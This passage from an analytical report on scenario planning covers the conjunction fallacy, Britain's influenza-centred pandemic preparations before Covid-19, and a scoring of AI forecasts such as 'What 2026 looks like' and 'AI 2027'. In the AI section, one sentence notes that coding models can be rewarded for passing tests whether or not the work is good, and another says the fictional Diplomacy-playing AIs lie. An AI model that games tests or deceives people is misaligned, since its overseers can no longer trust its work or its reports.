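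Experts at the port who worked with a single scenario tended to shift their opinions towards it. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour. For wasteful investments, 69 per cent of the changes were against. However, Phadnis and colleagues defined "useful" and "wasteful" by the votes of the same groups of experts, so some people may simply have moved towards their colleagues' opinion. Someone who reads only one detailed story, such as *AI 2027*, could be drawn towards it in the same way, but would not have the afternoon session in which these experts heard about other futures.

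The most encouraging result came from the third agency, where 27 experts chose between four ways of investing, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for a general purpose. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for a more flexible one rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This is probably the right shift for someone who expects a large change but can't foresee its form. But Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. They also could not show that the flexible choices were better, and flexibility is a disadvantage if a bridge needs repairing now.

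Later laboratory evidence is consistent with this. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports an experiment in which people played a business game they could succeed in only by changing strategy. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to switch to the winning strategy. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with their old strategy. This is a drawback because successful organisations often have the most to lose from a change of form.

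There is very little evidence on whether companies that use scenarios do better. The European Environment Agency found one study that compared them with companies that don't, and it covered two British industries. Among IT consultancies, scenario users tended to have higher profits, but that might only be because profitable firms can afford to hold scenario workshops. The results for water companies were mixed.

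Derbyshire and colleagues therefore want many more experiments. Their ideal is a full scenario exercise with the staff of a real company, repeated at several others to see whether the same effects appear. They acknowledge that this is hard to do well. A company can't easily assign half its executives to a scenario group and keep the other half from hearing about it.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

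Detail gives a scenario much of its force, but it can also distort people's sense of how likely the scenario is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. About 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

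This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Adding a condition to a scenario can never raise its probability. Judging the more detailed scenario to be more likely is an error that Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

They found the same error in forecasts. One group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than a thousand people. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood would also have counted for the first group. At a conference in 1982, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic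 relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations, and their figure was roughly three times as high.

In the flood example, the number of deaths is the magnitude and the earthquake is part of the form. Mentioning the earthquake made people think a disaster of that magnitude was more likely, when it should have made them think it was less likely. The error grows as the story gets longer. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 33 per cent chance of happening. Readers who find each step believable may think the chance is much higher.

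Wack used the same arithmetic to make managers doubt one of Shell's optimistic scenarios, which required large oil discoveries in every major region. The company's own exploration staff gave each region about a 30 per cent chance, so the chance that all of them would succeed was very small. Managers who had taken continued growth for granted could see how many things would have to go right for it to continue.

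Schoemaker suggested that scenarios might put the conjunction fallacy to good use. People neglect futures they find hard to imagine, and a vivid story could correct this by making such a future feel more likely. Derbyshire and colleagues think the evidence is turning against this idea, since neither their own experiment nor the transport workshops showed the effect Schoemaker had found. The fallacy itself is much better established than its role in scenario planning. Fewer people commit it when asked how many cases out of a hundred would fit each description, so planners who want to estimate a scenario's probability should probably phrase the question that way.

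### If scenarios are not predictions

Practitioners' standard reply is that scenarios aren't meant to predict. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, present the method as a way to improve strategy and learn "without trying to predict the future". Hines (2009), in *How accurate are your forecasts*, says that clients decide whether to act on a forecast at about the time they receive it, so in a sense its eventual accuracy doesn't matter. He concedes that futurists often have no credible answer when someone asks how accurate they are.

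It is reasonable to defend scenarios as preparation rather than prediction, since a fire drill is useful even if there is never a fire. But practitioners who use this defense can't also cite Shell's foresight in 1973 as proof that the method works. If they count scenarios that come true as successes and excuse the rest as never having been predictions, no outcome can count against the method.

Planners could decide in advance what would count as failure for a set of scenarios. A paper by Hulme and Dessai, as summarised by the European Environment Agency, distinguishes success in prediction, in decisions and in learning, and each has a corresponding failure. The set has failed as a prediction if what happened lies outside every scenario and the planners could have thought of it. It has failed as a guide to decisions if nobody changed a plan, or if the changed plans did worse than the old ones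 would have. It has failed as an aid to learning if the participants' picture of the future has not changed a year later.

Scenario planning often seems to leave decisions unchanged. According to strategy+business, most companies that create scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies had published. Many treated the work as a formality, and only some could identify a definite change in investment, business model or risk management. Chermack and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has no standard, objective criteria for a good scenario.

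### Sets that vary only the magnitude

A set of scenarios can look varied and still assume a single form. Wack gives the example of two futures, one with oil at $20 a barrel and the other with oil at $40, and says that such scenarios don't help anyone make decisions.

A simple way to test whether scenarios differ in form is to cross out the numbers. Suppose the cable company in Milltown had written three scenarios in 1985, in which 10, 30 or 50 per cent of households would order their groceries on its terminals. Without the percentages, these are the same scenario. The company would have needed another in which households ordered on some other device and its terminals went unused.

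Other signs also suggest that a set of scenarios varies in magnitude but not in form. The same organisation may do the important things in every scenario, or the same cause may produce the harm, as in Britain's worst-case scenarios for a large pandemic, which assumed influenza. The recommended plans may differ only in quantity, so that the cable company buys 1,000 terminals in one scenario and 5,000 in another. If no scenario makes anything the planners own or know how to do less valuable, the planners have probably left out the changes of form that would hurt them most. The early indicators may also all track one figure, such as monthly terminal sales.

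The popular method of crossing two uncertainties can encourage this, especially if both are quantities, such as economic growth and the price of energy. The European Environment Agency cites Postma and Liebl's argument that the usual approach also excludes paradoxical developments, because planners discard combinations that seem inconsistent. Postma and Liebl suggest picking an unlikely future and asking what would have to happen to bring it about.

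Sometimes planners do vary the form, but their superiors reject the result. Chermack and colleagues summarise a case study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, co-written by someone who had worked at the agency for more than thirty years. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that considered the growing abilities of private companies and other countries in space. In one, the center's main job was to link NASA with these partners. Many of the leaders thought it unrealistic that companies would fly people into space. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which were organised around destinations and reinforced the center's traditional assumptions. The idea of working with partners gradually gained acceptance anyway, and in 2020 two NASA astronauts flew to the International Space Station in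 a capsule that SpaceX had built and operated.

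## How Britain planned for the wrong pandemic

For a decade before 2020, a pandemic was at the top of the British government's risk registers. Officials planned for an influenza pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus, and ministers abandoned their only pandemic strategy almost at once. The *Module 1 report* of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, was published in July 2024 and covers the years of preparation. The case is unusually well documented because the planners wrote down their figures in advance and many later gave evidence under oath.

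### Two scenarios and the gap between them

British officials plan for emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version of a risk that is severe but plausible. Hospitals, councils and ministries use it to decide how much to prepare for. Officials leave out anything too unlikely, which in 2014 and 2016 meant any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. They usually wrote a single scenario for each group of risks. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, warned in 2010 that people might mistake such a scenario for a prediction.

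For infectious diseases there were two scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other new disease.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

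The health department based its figures for other new diseases only on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 but nobody in Britain. It did so even though the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that an outbreak of a new disease was probable, but that the committee could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further.

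Hallett (2024) puts British deaths involving Covid-19 at 225,668 by June 2023 in *Module 1*, the printed edition of the same report. That is a little over a quarter of the 2019 figure for influenza and more than 1,100 times the figure for other new diseases.

The comparison with influenza is misleading, though, because the influenza scenario assumed that nothing would slow the disease, whereas Covid-19 killed that many people despite lockdowns and vaccines. Hallett gives a fatality rate of 0.67 to 1.18 per cent of those infected. If 90 per cent of Britain's 67 million people had caught the virus at those rates, about 400,000 to 710,000 would have died. The estimate is crude, and the fatality rate would probably have risen once the hospitals were full, but it suggests that the influenza planners had the magnitude roughly right.

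The government had a scenario for an influenza pandemic of about the right magnitude, but none for a coronavirus on that scale. Its scenario for the right family of viruses had a magnitude that was too low by a factor of about a thousand.

The planners' error about form went beyond the virus, because they also assumed that nobody could stop influenza from spreading and that basic contact tracing would be enough to stop anything else. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" of coping with a pandemic instead of preventing its effects was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, though he had also left it in place for 18 months. Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. He believed the government had given too little thought to stopping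 a pandemic, but that it also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

### How the assumption spread

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die. With the population of 2020, that gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The strategy's aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three. According to the strategy, containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and local measures could not be relied on even to buy time. Healthy people were to carry on as normal for as long as possible. This made some sense for influenza, which usually passes from one person to the next within about three days, leaving contact tracers little time. Officials were supposed to be able to adapt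 the strategy to other diseases such as SARS, an idea summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Nobody updated the strategy before Covid-19 arrived.

Officials also rehearsed the two scenarios separately. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had handled MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the briefing paper nor the work on quarantine.

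Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an influenza pandemic already in its seventh week, so they could not practise stopping it early. Nobody at the health department or Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling outbreaks, asked how to slow a disease as unfamiliar as the one in Alice and as widespread as the one in Cygnus.

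In February 2017 ministers on a cabinet sub-committee agreed that planners should describe pandemics with various characteristics and consider "more radical measures" to control transmission. The board they set up to do the work left both tasks out of its plan.

The country's equipment and staffing reflected the same division. After the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, England's health service set up four centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. Public Health England described a few hundred cases as "large scale" and never planned for mass testing or contact tracing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) called containment one of the first lines of defence. Containment requires a system of testing, tracing and isolation that can grow quickly, and Britain had to build one from scratch during the pandemic.

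### Which preparations were useful

Some of the work on influenza helped in 2020, some was useless, and a few of the planners' assumptions made the response worse. The Inquiry's evidence roughly supports the division below, although the Inquiry did not classify the preparations this way.

| | Preparation | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Carried over** | Draft influenza bill | It provided the first framework for the Coronavirus Act, though it lacked some necessary powers |
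| | Plans for handling large numbers of deaths | They applied whatever the cause, though only some of the work was finished |
| | Masks, gowns and gloves | They were useful, but there were too few |
| **Did not carry over** | Influenza antivirals | They don't work against coronaviruses |
| | Beds for dangerous airborne diseases | Eight beds were far too few |
| | Contact tracing for small outbreaks | It could not expand fast enough |
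| **Misled** | The belief that nobody could stop the spread | Officials had not worked out when to use lockdowns, mass quarantine or border controls |
| | The scenario modelled on SARS | It suggested that any disease other than influenza would stay small |
| | Experience of swine flu in 2009 | That pandemic was mild, which made the country seem better prepared than it was |

The preparations that were still useful in 2020 mostly dealt with problems that many kinds of pandemic would cause. The assumptions about how a pandemic would unfold were misleading, and they did more harm than a useless stockpile because they discouraged other preparations. The Treasury, for example, had no plan for paying a whole population to stay at home. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said nobody had thought of lockdown as a possible policy until China imposed one in 2020. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist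 at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that lockdown was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it.

Britain's preparations in 2019 for leaving the European Union without a deal helped it respond to Covid-19. The government recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could later be moved to pandemic work, increased its stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. Oliver Dowden, then a minister in the Cabinet Office, said this had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic. But the work had also taken officials away from preparing for a pandemic.

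### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest single pandemic risk, so it was reasonable to give it priority. The mistake was planning for almost nothing else. SARS and MERS had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible, so Hallett rejected the claim by several witnesses and departments that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. The World Health Organization had listed SARS and MERS as research priorities in 2017, and the following year it added "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease not yet identified.

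The Inquiry made ten recommendations. It said governments should assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, give less weight to likelihood, and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as deal with its effects. At least every three years, they should reassess their strategy for major emergencies and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise. Hallett also wanted outside "red teams" to challenge official plans, and an independent body to advise on preparedness.

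Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. In her view, the system relied on identifying the right capabilities and adapting them quickly. This is a fair point about planning in general, but one more scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, would have exposed the gap. The missing scenario is easier to identify in hindsight, though, and a different disease might have exposed a different gap.

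Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, agreed with Hammond that a ready-made response to every possible disease was impossible, but said that some general capabilities would be useful against many diseases.

### Did South Korea foresee it?

South Korea was better prepared. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, it added hospital and isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It detected Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and soon began isolating people who might be contagious. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also scaled up testing and quarantine within days and restricted international travel early.

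Neither country needed unusual foresight to do this, because both had recently suffered outbreaks of a coronavirus disease and had fixed what went wrong. South Korea had modelled its preparations on MERS, which was a poor match for Covid-19 in some ways. MERS killed about a third of the people known to have caught it but infected only about 2,500 people worldwide, and doctors at first saw little sign of infection without symptoms. Covid-19 killed a far smaller share of those it infected, but it spread across the world and many infected people had no symptoms. South Korea's preparations still worked, probably because laboratories and contact tracers are useful against many diseases.

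Britain had much of the same information as South Korea. In 2003, after the country's only confirmed SARS infection, the virologist Philip Mortimer wrote that Britain needed better laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. Two years later, a report by the Health Protection Agency found that tracing and quarantine had controlled SARS abroad even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. South Korea's advantage therefore seems to have come less from knowing more than from having suffered badly enough to act on what it knew. Planners can't rely on past harm to prompt action against a danger that has never occurred.

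### Would the right plan have worked?

Britain might have done badly even if it had planned for a coronavirus, because it was not ready for influenza either. Exercise Cygnus found that the country's plans and capacity were "currently not sufficient" for a severe influenza pandemic. The cabinet sub-committee responsible for such threats stopped meeting after February 2017, and the board meant to fix the problems did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, work on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons was still unfinished.

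Britain had not maintained its stockpiles properly. STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds* reports that only a third of the masks in England's stockpile were usable, and that Scotland had none of the high-grade masks that healthcare staff needed. Hospitals ran at full capacity every winter, so they had little room for extra patients. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) summarises Hallett's later finding that healthcare systems "came close to collapse". High rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity also made the population more vulnerable.

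Some of the failures would also have occurred in a severe influenza pandemic, which suggests they came from neglect rather than from planning for the wrong kind of pandemic. The masks would still have been out of date, the hospitals full and the care homes short of staff. Better leadership and more money could have fixed these problems without a change to the planning scenario. But even a government that had carried out its influenza strategy perfectly would have had no mass testing system and no plan for a lockdown, because the strategy did not call for either.

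The health department had begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but it paused the work in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". Officials were short of time, and the study was easy to drop because their main scenario did not require quarantine.

### British planning in 2026

In March 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care replaced the 2011 strategy with its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which calls for response plans that cover the five main routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. Planning by route is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about form, because no government can plan for every virus that might emerge. By one estimate that Hallett cites, about 750,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds could spread to humans.

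The strategy commits the government to holding equipment, skilled staff and infrastructure that it can adapt to different diseases. The UK Health Security Agency, which replaced Public Health England, is to build an online test-ordering and contact-tracing service that can expand in any pandemic. DHSC plans to draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" by March 2027, with modules that would let ministers choose the powers they need.

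The government has changed its exercises too. In autumn 2025, every government department took part in Exercise Pegasus. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes it as the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The organisers deliberately chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics, in which participants had no immediate access to drugs or vaccines. The exercise showed that decision-making roles were still unclear, particularly for local organisations.

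Much of this has yet to happen. DHSC has given itself until 2030 to carry out most of the strategy, and it was not due to start adapting its plan for respiratory diseases to the other four routes of transmission until 2026. The Faculty of Public Health's *FPH Policy Response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy (2026)* welcomes the strategy but calls for improvements in several areas, including how leaders make decisions under uncertainty.

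The government still uses reasonable worst-case scenarios. The pandemic scenario in the 2025 National Risk Register has half the population falling ill and 840,000 people dying, almost the same figures as in 2019. It now describes a respiratory pandemic that nobody has managed to slow, and no longer assumes the cause is influenza.

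## How AI scenarios and threat models have matched events

Nobody could test Britain's pandemic scenarios until a pandemic came, but readers can already check much of what several people wrote about the future of AI between 2021 and 2025, because they gave dates only a few years ahead. The best-known AI scenarios contain clear errors of form, mostly about how companies would train AI and which organisations would matter. Among AI forecasters in general, though, errors of magnitude were more common, because most expected slower progress than there was.

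### The 2021 essay and its missing Diplomacy players

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imaginary history of AI up to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, starting with 2022 and taking each year as given when he wrote the next. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly, but he also said it was as realistic as he could make it, so it is fair to score it as a forecast. Collier (2026) went through it with him after the five years were up, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

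In the essay, AI assistants start to do "various serious economic tasks" in 2026. Kokotajlo thinks this happened about on time, with agents that can browse the web and work for long periods arriving in 2025. He also got the steps in between roughly right. He expected chatbots to be followed by models that write notes to themselves while they work out an answer, now called chain of thought, and then by groups of models that direct and check one another. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and the usual term now is agent frameworks.

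Kokotajlo was wrong about how companies would train the assistants. In his essay, they connect a language model to other components and train the whole system on games. The breakthrough comes in 2025, when an AI masters Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and a million people join a website to play against it. Companies actually trained their agents on maths, coding and web research problems. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the essay, but Kokotajlo recalls that it matched human players only if they didn't know it was an AI. He now says he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side, since processing video games is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

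The interview supports roughly the following scores.

| What Kokotajlo expected | Magnitude | Form | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful AI assistants by 2026 | Right, though he gave no figure | Wrong about training on games | Companies used coding, maths and research problems |
| Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 | Too low | Right | Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions |
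| A battle over chips between the US and China in 2024 | No figure | Right | American export controls came in 2022 |
| Enough new chip factories to ease the shortage in 2024 | Too high | – | Nearly all the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| Mass AI propaganda that divides up the internet by 2026 | Too high | Wrong | Some political sorting took place, but AI did not drive it |

The error about games would have led a safety team that relied on the essay to spend some of its time on the wrong problem. Diplomacy rewards players for lying, so the AIs in the essay often lie. A model trained on automatically marked coding problems is instead rewarded for passing the test, whether or not its work is any good.

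The essay is highly regarded. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, including the predictions about propaganda. Alexander is hardly neutral, since he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He wrote the essay for a workshop on such stories, and his is the one people remember, partly because its predictions turned out well.

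### *AI 2027* at three-quarters speed

Kokotajlo and four coauthors published his next scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research and builds superhuman systems during 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median estimates were later, so slower progress than in the scenario would not have surprised them much.

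The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. At that rate, an event forecast for 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. Individual measures varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, was expected to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5.

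The 65 per cent figure depends on how the results are averaged. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors reasonably chose to average by category, which lowered their grade, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 66 per cent of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error, but 104 per cent of the pace in their underlying model.

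In a discussion on Second Thoughts, an outside critic also disputed the grading, pointing to a very low score for how much AI was speeding up AI research. The *AI 2027* side replied that it had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. It said that most of the shortfall came from this lower starting point, not from slow growth, and that it wasn't obvious how to score that.

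The second grading, in August 2026, put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the forecast pace. The AI Futures Project had by then dropped some older predictions, including the software test that had gone badly, so the two grades are not strictly comparable, but progress does seem to have sped up. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the largest AI company, Anthropic, had annualised revenue of about $65 billion in September, against $38 billion in the scenario.

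A figure for pace measures how far off a scenario's dates are, and it makes sense only if events are following the course the scenario describes. Some events are, and its writers judge their section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, to be "very on-point". Events differed from the scenario in three other areas.

The first error of form concerns the race between companies. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now think the leading American company is at most two months ahead. One reader replied that different companies lead in different areas, so it may not make sense to speak of a leader. The error is significant because much of the plot depends on one company having secrets that nobody else has. A government that had prepared to supervise one company would need to supervise several.

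The scenario was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones, since one analysis puts the gap at around seven months. But it seems to have been wrong about what the Chinese government would do in response. It has China's leaders take control of the country's AI research in mid-2026 and build a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant, and its authors think they would have heard if anything like this had happened.

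The scenario *AI 2027* has the US defence department quietly hiring OpenBrain, a fictional AI company. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, but in February 2026 it labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused some of its terms. A federal judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this dispute to a passage in the scenario where the authorities sideline or fire "AI safety sympathizers". The match is loose, because the passage is about individuals inside a company and is set in May 2027.

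In 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters thought the AI 2027 scenario was too fast, so their later view that parts of it are coming true carries more weight than the same view from its authors. But they chose passages that resembled recent news, without a scoring rule, and they acknowledge that they can't measure how many details were right. They moved their median forecast for superhuman coding only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

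Some of the scenario's claims about late 2026 are easier to score. In the part that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the stock market rises 30 per cent over the year, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil". The first two have numbers and a date, so anyone can check them in January 2027.

### Open models that did not fade

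Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024. Two years later, the scorer cited earlier on proprietary models graded eight of its main predictions, rating three on track, one wrong, two open, and two too early to judge. The three on-track predictions were mainly about magnitude. Models were outperforming college graduates on many kinds of office work, computing power and algorithms were improving at about the forecast rate, and investment had grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected.

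Aschenbrenner predicted that openly available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms, and this was the prediction marked wrong. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones and far cheaper to use. He foresaw the growth in AI's abilities but was wrong about who would have them. This weakens his essay's case for locking down the laboratories, because keeping a model from a rival gains only a few months if the rival can soon download something similar.

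A commenter objected that even a gap of a few months could matter in an arms race. The scorer partly agreed, replying that the leading companies might still have an advantage even if open models didn't fade.

The scorecard also shows how quickly a verdict about AI can go out of date. The scorer gave no credit for Aschenbrenner's forecast of roughly $100 billion a year in AI revenue, when actual revenue was running well below that. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate by July.

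### Most forecasters expected too little

Scenario writers are few, and people read them partly because their views are unusual, so surveys give a better idea of what informed people expected. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people made predictions about the end of 2025.

| Outcome | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
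| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the four tests but underestimated revenue by almost half. This is surprising because they expected unusually fast AI progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was several months old. But even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of only $19 billion.

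They overestimated how much the public would worry. *AI 2027* made the same mistake, and in August its forecasters called public attention their biggest error. In both cases, forecasters expected the technology to alarm people sooner than it did, or at least sooner than polls recorded.

Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd scored his own predictions alongside those of a large panel that included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions). In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the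 time by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Their median predictions were between three and four hours, but according to Todd a model had already reached three hours in April.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd attributes his own errors to expecting progress to fall back towards its slower rate before 2024, and to thinking about test scores in the wrong way. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the next similar advance might raise a score from 10 per cent to 20, and forecasters who add a few points at a time will miss this.

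The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The seven Millennium Prize problems each carry a prize of a million dollars. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

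In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids flow. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the check the next day. The researchers' median forecast was off by 28 years.

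Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) may stay open despite Alpöge's proof, because it specifies the form a solution must take. It requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude and released computer code instead of a traditional paper, so his proof doesn't qualify. The median forecast among the question's 17 forecasters was December 2035. If a journal takes several years to publish a qualifying proof, that date could look fairly accurate, even though the forecasters probably did not expect AI to be this good at mathematics in 2026.

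Some forecasters expected too much of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions and had settled five by August. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, and the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025. But the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its 20 per cent hit rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

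### Frey and Osborne's safe jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needed.

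Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 per cent is difficult to score because they estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs, and were vague about the date. Many newspapers reported it as a forecast of unemployment. That forecast would so far be wrong, since Todd finds no large effect of AI on employment overall.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations in "The Future of Employment" is easier to compare with events because it shows which workers they expected automation to affect, mainly low-paid workers with little education. They gave telemarketers a 99 per cent chance of automation and customer service representatives 55 per cent, but gave software application developers only about 4 per cent and mathematicians about 5 per cent.

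Using payroll records for millions of American workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence* that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20 per cent since late 2022. They found a similar pattern in customer service. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR (2026), which thinks AI may be part of the reason.

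Customer service fits Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking reasonably well, but software development, which they rated as low risk, does not. They assumed that machines would struggle with creative work, but language models could write code before robots could do most manual jobs. Software development was one of the first occupations where AI seems to have reduced hiring. The evidence is still limited because it concerns young workers, and a fall in hiring can have other causes, such as higher interest rates.

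### Influence campaigns

Forecasts of harm are harder to evaluate than forecasts of test scores, because companies and governments often don't publish what they know, and people who believe a warning may prevent the harm. The comparisons below also rest on only two early threat models, and Kokotajlo was the main author of both.

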